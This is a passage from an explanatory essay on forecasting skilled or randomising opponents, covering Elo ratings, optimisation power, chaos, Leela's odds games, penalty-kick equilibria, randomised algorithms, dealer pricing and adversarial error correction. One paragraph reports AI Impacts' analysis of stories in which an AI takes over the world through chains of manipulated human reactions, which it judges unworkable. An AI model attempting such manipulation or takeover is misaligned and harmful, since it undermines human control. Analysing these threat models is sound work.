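| A pinball falls into the hole | Yes, by area | From a new start, but not past a barrier | Yes |
| About half of many tosses are heads | No | No | Yes |
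| A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C | Yes | Yes, within the heater's power | Only if the forecaster can see the room temperature |

Simple control systems also reach predictable results by unpredictable steps, so this pattern alone is not a sign of intelligence. The thermostat's steps are hard to predict for a different reason than Kasparov's. The forecaster was unsure only about the weather and the guests. A forecaster who can read the thermometer knows what the thermostat will do next, because it heats below 20 degrees and stops above. A weak player facing Kasparov can see the whole board and is still unsure of his next move, because the player doesn't know which moves are good.

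### How sure should the forecaster be?

Elo ratings turn a belief about skill into a result forecast. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 per cent, 400 points gives 91 per cent and 800 points gives 99 per cent. The formula does not separate wins from draws. A score of 76 per cent over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

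The formula uses ratings that come entirely from past results, not chess positions, so a forecaster who doesn't know how the pieces move can use it. The forecast also becomes more certain over a longer contest. If there are no draws, a player who wins 76 per cent of single games will win an 11-game match about 97 per cent of the time.

A forecast of 99 per cent should still fail about once in 100 times. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a game in which Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. Players usually reserve "super-GM" for people who have been rated above 2700. Against an opponent rated exactly 2700, the formula gives a player rated 1858 an expected score of 0.8 per cent. ChessBase's *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (2026) includes an upset with a rating gap of almost 600 points, for which the weaker player's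 expected score is about 3 per cent. ChessBase chose these games because they were upsets, so they do not show that the formula is wrong. A test would need the results of all games with similar rating gaps.

Ratings also average over opponents, so a player who has found a particular opponent's weakness can do far better than the formula predicts, as amateurs have done against very strong Go programs.

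### Optimisation power

Elo compares players with each other. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure that needs no opponent. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent wants them, and find the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred:

$$\text{optimisation power}=-\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good}}{\text{all outcomes}}\right)$$

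Four of the 1,024 routes reach the airport in time. If the passenger cares only about arriving in time, a driver who takes one of those four has achieved $-\log_2(4/1024)=8$ bits. If the passenger wants the single fastest route and the driver finds it, the figure is 10 bits. Getting between 45 and 55 per cent heads in a thousand tosses counts as about 0.002 bits, however much someone wanted that result.

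The measured amount of optimisation depends on which outcomes count as possible and how likely each one was to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by comparing the outcome with a default, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. This solves the pinball problem. A ball that nobody touches ends up in the hole almost every time, so by that default, falling in counts as close to zero bits of optimisation. A skilled player who keeps the ball out of the hole for ten minutes would score highly. If every spot on the table were instead treated as equally likely, and the hole took up a thousandth of the area, falling in would count as about 10 bits.

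The measure also doesn't account for effort. A driver who knows the way and one who checks all 1,024 routes on a map both score 8 bits, and one reader complained that a useful measure should include the number of attempts. Another reader pointed out that a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. If any optimiser at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

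Yudkowsky argues that describing a system in terms of goals becomes useful when people can disturb the system and cannot predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow result. Ten heads in a row count as 10 bits if the coin "wants" heads, but if a coin always lands heads, it is simpler to say that than to say the coin "wants" heads.

### Skill ceilings and chaos

A better player can win only if the game leaves room to improve on the opponent's play. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. In noughts and crosses, people already play as well as possible, so a careful adult should draw with a superhuman opponent. Chess leaves a lot of room to improve on human play, and computers have done so since 1997. In pinball, even the best possible player could not plan a shot if the ball had to bounce more than a few times before returning.

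The reason is chaos, which means that small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts works this out for an idealised table where a ball bounces between three round discs with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and gaps $L$ of 5 cm. If the ball is slightly off its intended line, it strikes the disc at a slightly different point, where the surface faces another way. This changes the angle of impact by at least the error divided by $R$. The bounce doubles the change in angle, and the two paths then spread apart as the ball crosses the gap. The error at the next disc is therefore at least

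$$\frac{2L}{R}=5$$

times as large as before. An error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball might miss the next disc altogether. More intelligence would not help, because nobody can place the ball more precisely than that.

Even so, some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that bring it back to the flippers, avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A forecaster can therefore be confident that a professional will outscore a novice, but not that anyone will keep the ball among those discs for 20 bounces.

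Being able to correct course makes it much easier to control what you cannot predict. According to AI Impacts, nobody can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, yet people can partly control it by seeding clouds and adjusting what they do every day. The driver and the thermostat also keep correcting. A plan that relies on a single action to set off a long chain of other people's reactions can't be corrected along the way. AI Impacts considers stories in which an AI takes over the world by changing somebody's tone of voice, and concludes that no intelligence could make the predictions such a plan needs.

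### Giving a grandmaster an extra piece

A big enough handicap can cancel any advantage in skill. In chess, a stronger player who starts without one of their pieces is "giving odds." Even if a program is far stronger than any human in an ordinary game, a forecaster has to weigh that strength against the missing piece.

Programs based on Leela Chess Zero have played this way against many strong players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches from 2024 in which Leela started without one of its knights. David Navara beat an early version that used an ordinary Leela network. Nine months later Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, lost to a network trained for handicap games. That network had also beaten Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

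Joel Benjamin, who had been IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov, then played eight slow games at the same odds and narrowly won. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes the score from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the handicap programs. A day later, Kaufman reported in the same discussion that Fabiano Caruana, then the world number two, had drawn one of nine fast games and lost the rest. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports a similar defeat for Hikaru Nakamura.

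Later games used larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers slow games in which Leela started without a rook against players rated from 1900 to 2463. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. There was a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize.

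| Date | Opponent | Leela gave | Time for each player's moves | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | Fast, mostly 3 min + 2 sec a move | 3 out of 10 |
| Late 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 sec | 15 out of 18 |
| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | Fast, mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 9.5 out of 14 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 sec (Leela moved in about a second) | 3.5 out of 8 |
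| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 sec | 8.5 out of 9 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | Fast | 14 out of 16 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 sec (Leela played at blitz speed) | 22 out of 31 |
| March 2026 | Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 sec | 14 out of 34 |

The results depend heavily on how long the human has to think. In slower games in Jerusalem, Leela scored 71 per cent against players with an average rating of 2166. The Elo formula converts that score into a lead of 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. In fast games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it performed like a player rated 2909, almost 600 points higher.

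Time matters so much because Leela can win only if its opponents make mistakes. A perfect player with an extra rook would win every game, and even in Jerusalem nobody beat Leela at rook odds with a Stockfish accuracy below 97 per cent. Some players lost with an accuracy above 90 per cent. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in these games finding the best move matters less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to worsen its position to create chances to win, for instance by giving up more pawns. A surprising sacrifice from Leela at these odds is therefore much stronger evidence that the right reply is hard to find than that the sacrifice is sound.

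Kaufman estimated from the Jerusalem games that a slow game would be even for a player rated about 2400 with an extra rook, or about 2600 with an extra knight. The knight estimate is based on very few slow games. If it is right, a grandmaster rated 2700 who starts a knight ahead should score about 64 per cent against a program that no human can beat without a handicap.

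## Opponents who randomise on purpose

Someone who understood chess as well as Kasparov could predict many more of his moves than a weak player could. But some capable opponents are hard for even their equals to predict, because they leave part of the choice to chance. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing among moves at random, with deliberately chosen probabilities.

A perfect chess player would not need to randomise. The players take turns and both see the whole board, so a perfect player could publish their reply to every possible position before the game and still get the best result available. A football goalkeeper, by contrast, would be much easier to beat if they announced before a penalty which way they would dive.

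### Solving a penalty kick

The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal line, which is too fast for a goalkeeper to wait and see where it is going. Kicker and keeper therefore have to choose a side at the same moment. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right, and a weaker side. He counted the few shots down the middle as shots to the natural side. The kickers scored at these rates:

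| | Keeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Keeper dives to the kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

A kicker who sticks to one side does best to choose the natural side, but will score only 69.9 per cent of the time once keepers notice. A keeper who always dives the same way does best to choose the kicker's weaker side, but will concede 92.9 per cent of penalties once kickers notice.

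The *minimax theorem*, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, says that mixed strategies close this gap. It covers every game with two players and a finite number of options in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If $k$ and $g$ are the probabilities with which the kicker and the keeper choose the weaker side, and $S(k,g)$ is the resulting share of penalties scored, then

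$$\max_k \min_g S(k,g)=\min_g \max_k S(k,g)$$

The left side is the highest payoff the kicker can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff the keeper can hold the kicker to. The two are equal, and this number is called the *value of the game*.

To find it, suppose the keeper wants to give the kicker no reason to prefer either side. Both kicks must then score equally often:

$$58.30g+94.97(1-g)=92.91g+69.92(1-g)$$

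This gives $g = 25.05/59.66$, or 42.0 per cent, and kickers then score 79.6 per cent of the time whichever side they choose. The same reasoning for the kicker gives $k = 22.99/59.66$, or 38.5 per cent. Neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities, so this pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*.

The professionals came very close to these figures:

| Share of choices to the kicker's weaker side | Equilibrium | Observed |
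|---|---|---|
| Goalkeepers | 41.99% | 42.31% |
| Kickers | 38.54% | 39.98% |

An opponent who knew about the small differences would have gained little. A kicker who exploited the keepers' actual frequencies could have raised the scoring rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a keeper who exploited the kickers' frequencies could have cut it by about half a point.

### Why a coin is not good enough

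Suppose another goalkeeper tosses a coin before every penalty and dives to each side half the time. A kicker who notices can always shoot to the natural side and score

$$0.5\times 92.91+0.5\times 69.92=81.4 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time. That is 1.8 points more than the keeper needed to concede, or about 18 extra goals in 1,000 penalties.

You cannot tell from a single dive which keeper is tossing the coin. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 300 dives to tell a keeper who picks the weaker side 42 per cent of the time from one who picks it 50 per cent of the time, and none of the 20 keepers whom Palacios-Huerta tested individually had faced more than 50 penalties. Kickers who keep to their equilibrium probabilities will score 79.6 per cent of the time against either keeper, but a kicker who takes advantage of the coin can score more often. The keeper with the tuned probabilities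 will concede no more than 79.6 per cent of penalties on average, even if the kicker knows exactly what those probabilities are.

The draw is noise in both cases, because it does not depend on which dive will turn out well. Anyone who judged consistency by repeating the same situation, as researchers do with AI models, would count this deliberate variation as incoherence. The goalkeeper's skill lies in choosing the probabilities and in diving well enough to produce the scoring rates. So a randomised copy of this goalkeeper, unlike the copy of Kasparov, can be as good as the original if the forecaster gives it the right probabilities and the same diving ability.

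A goalkeeper's surprising dive, unlike Kasparov's queen sacrifice, is not evidence of a good choice, because the goalkeeper would have dived the same way whichever side the kicker had chosen.

In some games, a weak player can remove a stronger opponent's advantage by choosing moves at random. Anyone who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will, on average, win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third against any opponent who cannot foresee the die. Knowing that the opponent is far more intelligent should not change that forecast. The drawback is that random play does no better against somebody who plays rock every time.

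A die works here because the game is symmetric, which makes equal probabilities correct. In poker, a player has to work out how often to bluff with each hand, which is far beyond a beginner. In January 2017 Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program that approximated an equilibrium strategy, did this well enough to beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker.

### How well do professionals randomise?

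Besides choosing each option with the right average frequency, a player using a good mixed strategy should succeed equally often with both options and follow no pattern that an opponent could learn. Palacios-Huerta tested both predictions on the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had been involved in at least 30 penalties. Success rates on the two sides differed significantly for three of the 42 players, when chance alone would produce about two. He also found that the players' choices did not depend on earlier ones.

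With so few kicks per player, the test can miss large differences. One kicker scored 13 of 14 penalties to his weaker side and 18 of 26 to his natural side, a gap that was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) also note in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* that each kicker faced many different goalkeepers. This is a problem because the right probabilities against one keeper may be wrong against another.

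Tennis avoids this problem because the same two players repeat the same contest for hours. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has to anticipate which. Walker and Wooders published the first study of this kind in 2001, using videos of ten famous men's matches. They found that serves to the left and right won points about equally often, as the theory predicts, but that players switched direction too often to be random. According to *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025), their data contained only 3,216 serves. Win rates for the two directions differed by at least 5 per cent in 29 of the 40 comparisons, but only two of the differences were significant.

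Gauriot and colleagues repeated the test with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. Even with that much data, they could not reject the hypothesis that men had equal win rates for the two serve directions. The women's results fitted less well, but the misfit came from matches in which the receiver ranked in the lower half. The receiver has to make the server's two options equally good, just as the goalkeeper does for the kicker. Neither men nor women fully met the second prediction, since the direction of one serve helped to predict the next. Higher-ranked men were less predictable in this way than lower-ranked men.

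In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), Anderson, Rosen and colleagues found more to exploit than earlier work had. They added serves aimed at the receiver's body and let the chance of success depend on the score and the two previous first serves. They rejected equal win rates across serve directions for most of the elite players they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They estimated that choosing the best direction at every point would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent.

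Part of that increase comes from the scoring system, because a server who raises their chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 per cent raises their chance of winning the game from 50 to 62.3 per cent. The estimate also assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving as before while Nadal followed a fixed plan. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend the plan, because receivers would eventually learn it. They also calculated randomised strategies that would be harder to detect but still improved the servers' results significantly.

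*Minimax Under Pressure* looked at ten of the best male servers from 2010 to 2015 and separated ordinary points from those that could decide a game or a set. The data looked consistent with the theory when all points were pooled, but separating them showed that win rates were unequal and that the players relied more on their best serves when the pressure was high. The study's historical example is the 1980 Wimbledon final. Serving from the left-hand side of the court, John McEnroe aimed at Björn Borg's forehand about half the time overall but only 20 per cent of the time at 30–40. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving across to his backhand before McEnroe had served.

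McEnroe's habit may have been good strategy. If a serve becomes less effective as the receiver gets used to it, a server may do best to save it for important points, and the study's tests cannot rule this out. But a forecaster who knew the score could have predicted his serves better than one who knew only his averages. Professionals seem to get their overall frequencies nearly right while leaving patterns in the order of their choices.

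### How badly does everyone else randomise?

Ordinary people's choices show much stronger patterns. Palacios-Huerta reports that essentially all earlier experiments found that people switch between options too often for their choices to be random. Long runs look suspicious to them, even though 100 tosses of a fair coin have about an 80% chance of including a run of at least six heads or six tails.

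People also struggle to play each option at the right frequency. In a card game O'Neill devised for a 1987 experiment, each player had four cards, and the equilibrium was to play the joker 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. When Gauriot and colleagues applied their test to the 5,250 choices in that experiment, it firmly rejected the hypothesis of equal win rates. The same test gave a much less clear result for professional women's tennis, even though there was far more data.

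Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a machine at Bell Laboratories in 1953 that exploited such habits. It played a game in which a person chose one of two options and the machine tried to guess which. The machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the person had won each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. For each situation, it recorded whether the person had then switched or stayed the last two times it arose. If they had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise, it guessed at random. The machine beat most people, though somebody choosing by coin toss would have broken even.

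A player who knew how the machine worked could win three rounds in four on average. Suppose the machine predicts that you will stay in a given situation because you stayed the last two times. You switch and win. The next time that situation comes up, the machine has one stay and one switch on record, so it picks at random. You switch again, with an even chance of winning. The machine now predicts a third switch, so you stay and win. Within each situation, you alternate between a certain win and an even chance, which averages 75 per cent, although you have to keep track of all eight situations. A kicker who always shoots to the natural side against the coin-tossing goalkeeper runs the same risk of being exploited as the machine. Once the keeper notices and dives that way every time, the kicker's scoring rate falls to 69.9 per cent.

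Wang, Xu and Zhou found a similar habit in a rock-paper-scissors experiment published in 2014. They had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six. Overall, the students chose the three options about equally often, as good randomisers would, but they tended to repeat a choice that had just won and change one that had just lost. An opponent who remembered the previous round could exploit this pattern.

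### Does randomness ever help a reasoner?

Yudkowsky argues in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that noise adds nothing to intelligence. If randomising a method improves it, the original must have been doing something foolish, and someone who understands the mistake can usually design a better method without randomness.

His main example is a lock with a four-number combination, where each number can take 20 values, making 160,000 combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 forever will almost certainly never open it. A program that enters random combinations will need 160,000 attempts on average, because it sometimes repeats itself. One that works through the list in order never repeats itself and needs about 80,000 on average. The random program does better than the first only because it repeats failed combinations less often.

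Yudkowsky also gives a general argument, which he credits to a reader called Nominull. A randomised method chooses among fixed methods by chance, so it cannot do better on average than the best of them, just as a program that imitates several chess players at random cannot outplay the best player. Similarly, against a goalkeeper whose probabilities never change, one side of the goal is always at least as good for the kicker as any mixture. A kicker needs to mix only because the keeper may respond to the kicker's method, and the argument does not apply to environments that respond in this way.

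Yudkowsky makes the same exception. He accepts that randomness can protect a player from an opponent who is smarter and knows how the player chooses. In his view, playing rock-paper-scissors at random makes the opponent's cleverness useless without making the player clever. That description fits a die, but it leaves out the calculation behind a goalkeeper's 42 per cent, which depends on all four scoring rates.

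His opponents thought that the exception covered much more than he allowed. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), Yudkowsky took up a standard method for combining the advice of several experts on yes-or-no questions. Every expert starts with the same weight and loses half of it with each mistake. The ordinary version of the method gives whichever answer has more weight behind it. The randomised version gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight. If there are $n$ experts and the best of them makes $m$ mistakes, the proven limits are

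$$\text{ordinary: } 2.41(m+\log_2 n)\qquad\text{randomised: } 1.39m+2\ln n$$

where the second is a limit on the average number of mistakes. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the limits are about 34 and 19. Randomising appears to have removed almost half the errors.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the proofs allow for the worst possible sequence of questions. In that sequence, whenever the ordinary method makes a mistake, slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong answer. The randomised method gets about half of those questions right, but the proof assumes that whoever sets the questions cannot foresee its random numbers. If they could, the better limit would no longer hold.

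He predicted that the ordinary method would do better on most real problems. Suppose one answer has three quarters of the weight, and such answers are right 75 per cent of the time. The ordinary method is then right 75 per cent of the time, but the randomised one is right only $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5$ per cent of the time. A reader who simulated experts with independent errors also found that the randomised method did worse on average, and that both methods made far fewer mistakes than their upper limits.

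Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in the comments. He agreed that randomness cannot improve the average result when the probabilities of the inputs are known, for the reason Nominull gave. But he pointed out that programmers seldom know those probabilities, and gave an example in which randomness helps a great deal. A string has $n$ digits, a quarter of which are 1s and the rest 0s. The 1s are either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which.

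A method that inspects digits in a fixed order may have to look at $n/4+1$ of them, because the 1s may be in the last places it checks. If it inspects digits at random, each look has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a 1, which settles the question. It therefore needs about four looks on average, however long the string is and wherever the 1s are. For a string of a million digits, the fixed-order method needs 250,001 looks at worst, while the random method needs about four on average.

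Several readers called this comparison unfair because it set the worst case of one method against the average of the other. If the 1s are arranged at random, a fixed order that alternates between the halves also needs only about four looks on average. Aaronson replied that his average is over the method's own random draws, which the programmer controls, and holds for every string. The average for the fixed order holds only if the strings really are arranged at random.

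Yudkowsky suggested replacing "in the worst case" with a phrase about a superintelligent adversary who can read everything in your mind except the random digits. Aaronson accepted that computer scientists reason as if they faced such an adversary, but said they do so to avoid relying on guesses about which inputs will turn up.

Bad inputs can be common even when nobody is trying to cause trouble. Readers mentioned *quicksort*, which sorts a list by picking one item, separating the rest into smaller and larger items, then doing the same to each group. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, as lists often are in practice, each round removes only one item. Sorting a million items then takes about 500 billion comparisons, compared with about 25 million on average if it picks items at random.

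Yudkowsky could reply that a programmer who knows this should pick the middle item instead. That solves the problem for sorted lists, but other arrangements will still be slow, and the programmer may not know which will occur. Yudkowsky accepts that using everything one knows can take more effort than it is worth, and that a random choice is then reasonable. The remaining disagreement is about how often a reasoner knows enough to do without randomness. Aaronson's answer seems more useful for a programmer whose code has to handle whatever strangers give it.

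Computer scientists also have a precise version of the question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve without randomness in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. BPP is the corresponding class for programs that may use random numbers and are allowed a small chance of error on each input. Most researchers expect the two classes to be the same, but Chen and Tell (2023) still called this a conjecture in *New ways of studying the BPP = P conjecture*. Even if the classes are the same, avoiding randomness could make a program much slower, because the fixed power may be larger.

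The main reason to expect them to be the same is that a computer can produce random-looking numbers by following a fixed rule, and Aaronson noted that good enough rules would make true randomness unnecessary for these problems. A goalkeeper facing a penalty could likewise read the digits of pi in pairs and dive to the kicker's weaker side whenever a pair was below 42, as long as no kicker worked out where in the digits the keeper had started.

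## The same inference in markets, coding and security

Share dealers, communications engineers and security planners all deal with events that might be noise or somebody's choice. Each profession worked out independently how much the difference matters.

### Who is on the other side of the trade?

A dealer in a company's shares quotes an *ask*, the price at which the dealer will sell a share, and a *bid*, the price at which the dealer will buy one. Some customers know more than the dealer about what the share is worth. Others trade for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. The dealer cannot tell which kind a given customer is.

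Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, calculated what prices such a dealer should quote. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Of every 100 customers, 20 know the value and buy if it is 100 or sell if it is 0. The other 80 buy or sell at random. The dealer has no costs, and competition from other dealers keeps the dealer's average profit at zero.

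On average, 10 of the 100 customers will be informed buyers and 40 will be uninformed buyers. If the ask is $A$, the dealer loses $100-A$ to each informed buyer and gains an average of $A-50$ from each uninformed one. To break even, the dealer needs

$$10(100-A)=40(A-50)$$

which gives an ask of 60. The same reasoning gives a bid of 40. If nobody were informed, both prices would be 50.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If the share is worth 100, 60 per cent of customers will buy, and if it is worth 0, 40 per cent will. A purchase therefore raises the chance that the share is worth 100 from 50 to 60 per cent. The ask is the dealer's estimate of the share's value after a purchase.

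Before a customer says anything, the dealer gives a purchase a probability of 50 per cent, whether or not the market has informed traders. A purchase therefore carries 1 bit of surprise in either case. But it raises the dealer's estimate by 10 if there are informed traders and leaves it unchanged if there are none, just as a queen sacrifice is evidence when Kasparov plays it but not when the randomised copy does.

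The dealer learns from every trade. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the share is worth 100 by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each sale divides them by 1.5. After one purchase, the dealer should ask about 69 and bid 50. The dealer needs about 60 trades on average to become 99 per cent sure of the true value. If only 10 per cent of customers were informed, the opening prices would be closer together, at 55 and 45, but reaching the same confidence would take about 230 trades.

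The uninformed customers pay for this. At the opening prices, each informed customer gains 40 and each uninformed one loses 10 on average, so the 20 informed customers take 800 from the 80 uninformed ones. In *Noise* (1986), Black argued that financial markets depend on such losers. He used the term *noise traders* for people who trade on noise as though it were information. Without them, a person who knew something about a company would realise that only somebody else with information would take the other side of the trade. One of the two must be making a mistake, and if the mistaken one declines, no trade happens.

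Glosten and Milgrom's uninformed customers may refuse to trade if the prices are bad enough. Suppose that what a share is worth to them varies evenly from 0 to 100, depending on how badly they need cash or want to save. With 20 per cent of customers informed, the dealer now has to ask 62.50 and bid 37.50, because some of the uninformed customers who would have covered the dealer's losses to informed ones stay away. As the informed share approaches half, the ask rises towards 100 and the bid falls towards 0, until nobody has a reason to trade.

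A reader of Yudkowsky's chess essay suggested treating the puzzle as a problem of this kind, in which one side has information that the other lacks. Glosten and Milgrom's informed traders may simply be people who are especially good at working out what public information implies, so the comparison can apply to Kasparov even though both players see the same board.

The dealer in this example needs only a single probability at each stage, although the same reader wondered whether a forecaster who faces a better-informed opponent should give a range, as the gap between bid and ask might suggest. The probability that the share is worth 100 is exactly 50 per cent before the trade, and exactly 60 or 40 per cent after it.

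Unlike Kasparov's opponent, the dealer doesn't know who is on the other side. Black thought that even traders often could not tell whether they were trading on information or noise. Somebody may trade on true news without realising that the price already reflects it, which is no better than trading on noise. Returns also vary so much that it is hard to show from a trader's record that they have an edge.

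### Random errors and chosen errors

When a message travels over a poor connection, some bits arrive flipped, with a 0 turned into a 1 or the reverse. To protect the message, the sender and receiver agree on a *code*, a list of permitted strings called codewords, one for each possible message. The receiver looks for the codeword closest to the string that arrived. The *rate* of a code is the number of message bits it carries for each bit sent. Sending every bit three times, for example, gives a rate of one third.

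*Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) traces the theory back to two models of error. In Shannon's model, each bit flips independently with probability $p$. In the model of Richard Hamming, another mathematician at Bell Laboratories, an adversary chooses which bits to flip, up to a fixed share of the total.

Against random flips, the highest rate at which long messages can get through reliably is

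$$1-h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is above zero whenever $p$ is less than one half. At exactly one half, the message received is unrelated to the message sent.

Suppose a codeword has 10,000 bits and random noise flips about 25 per cent of them. The received string then differs from the original in about 2,500 places. If the engineers picked the codewords at random, it differs from any other codeword in about 5,000 places. Both counts typically vary by only about 50, so the receiver can almost always identify the right codeword.

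An adversary can do far more damage than random noise with the same 2,500 flips. Two of these codewords typically differ in about 5,000 places. When the sender transmits one of them, the adversary flips half of those places to match the other. The received string is then equally close to both, so the receiver can only guess which one was sent. Random flips would change only about 1,250 of those places. The rest would fall where the two codewords agree, which doesn't make them harder to tell apart.

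To survive this attack, every pair of codewords must differ in more than half of their places. No large code can manage that, as Plotkin showed in 1960. *On the Capacity of Memoryless Adversary* (2014) gives a short proof. Look at one place in the codewords, and suppose that a share $x$ of them have a 1 there. Two codewords drawn at random differ in that place with probability

$$2x(1-x)\le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

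The same is true of every other place, so two randomly drawn codewords differ on average in at most half of their places. Drawing the same codeword twice lowers the average, but this is rare in a large code. The codewords therefore cannot all differ from one another in more than half of their places.

A very small code can escape the limit. If the only codewords are all 0s and all 1s, the adversary has to flip half the bits to cause confusion, but the sender can transmit only one bit of information. *Generalized List Decoding* (2019) notes that once the adversary can flip more than a quarter of the bits, there is a fixed maximum number of codewords, however long they are. At 30 per cent, the maximum is four. A 10,000-bit string can then carry only two bits of information with guaranteed correction, compared with nearly 1,200 if the flips are random.

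Below one quarter, nobody knows exactly what rate a code can guarantee against an adversary. The ranges in this table come from long-standing limits that Alrabiah and Guruswami quote:

| Share of bits flipped | Highest rate if the flips are random | Highest guaranteed rate if an adversary chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | Between 0.28 and 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.28 | Between 0.03 and 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0 |
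| 40% | 0.03 | 0 |

Alrabiah and Guruswami lowered the upper limits slightly, the first such improvement for general binary codes in nearly 50 years. Shannon had settled the equivalent question for random flips in 1948.

Engineers can recover most of the transmission rate they lose to the adversary by changing the rules a little. One option is *list decoding*, in which the receiver may answer with a short list of candidates. If the adversary moves the string halfway between two codewords, the receiver lists both. According to *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009), some codes can do this at rates close to $1-h(p)$, the limit for random flips.

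The sender and receiver can also use shared secret random numbers to choose a code, for example by shuffling the bits and disguising their values. The adversary would no longer know which flips do the most damage, so chosen errors would be little worse than random ones. Randomising protects a goalkeeper in the same way.

### Nature does not plot

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the two kinds of opponent as two devils in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). A scientist struggles against the devil of St Augustine, which is the disorder in nature. Nature may be hard to understand, but it does not bluff, and it does not change its methods once somebody has worked them out. The devil of the Manichaeans, a religious sect who believed in an active power of evil, is an opponent who will use any trick to win.

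Flood defences are a contest with the first devil, chance, because where a river rises does not depend on where the wall is lowest. *Nature plays with dice* argues that planners facing this kind of risk should concentrate resources on the sites where the money does the most good. When an opponent such as a terrorist chooses the target, it argues, they should instead spread resources to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

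This became a practical dispute in the United States after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk from 28 biological agents in 2006. The assessment used an event tree, a branching diagram of the steps in an attack. Experts assigned a probability to each branch, including those that represented the terrorists' decisions.

In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council published a review of the method. It accepted random variables for natural disasters, but said that using them alone to model terrorists' decisions was a fundamental problem. Terrorists watch the defences and adjust their plans, so the committee argued that the probability of an attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised against using the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

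DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a response to a draft of the review. It said that its experts came from the intelligence services and had considered the terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before giving their probabilities. DHS also objected that two of the committee's suggested models assumed that attackers know which plan will do the most harm, which even the US government, with years of work on computer models, could not always predict. DHS said that a realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* an attack will do, and that no such data existed.

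DHS was right that a probability can take account of an opponent's intelligence. A casual player's forecast of Kasparov's moves does this too, but the forecast is the same for Kasparov and the randomised copy. To predict the damage, a planner also needs to know how the choice of attack depends on whether the attack will work, and how that choice would change if the defences changed.

### A worked example

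Many official methods at the time calculated risk with the formula

$$\text{risk}=\text{threat}\times\text{vulnerability}\times\text{consequence}$$

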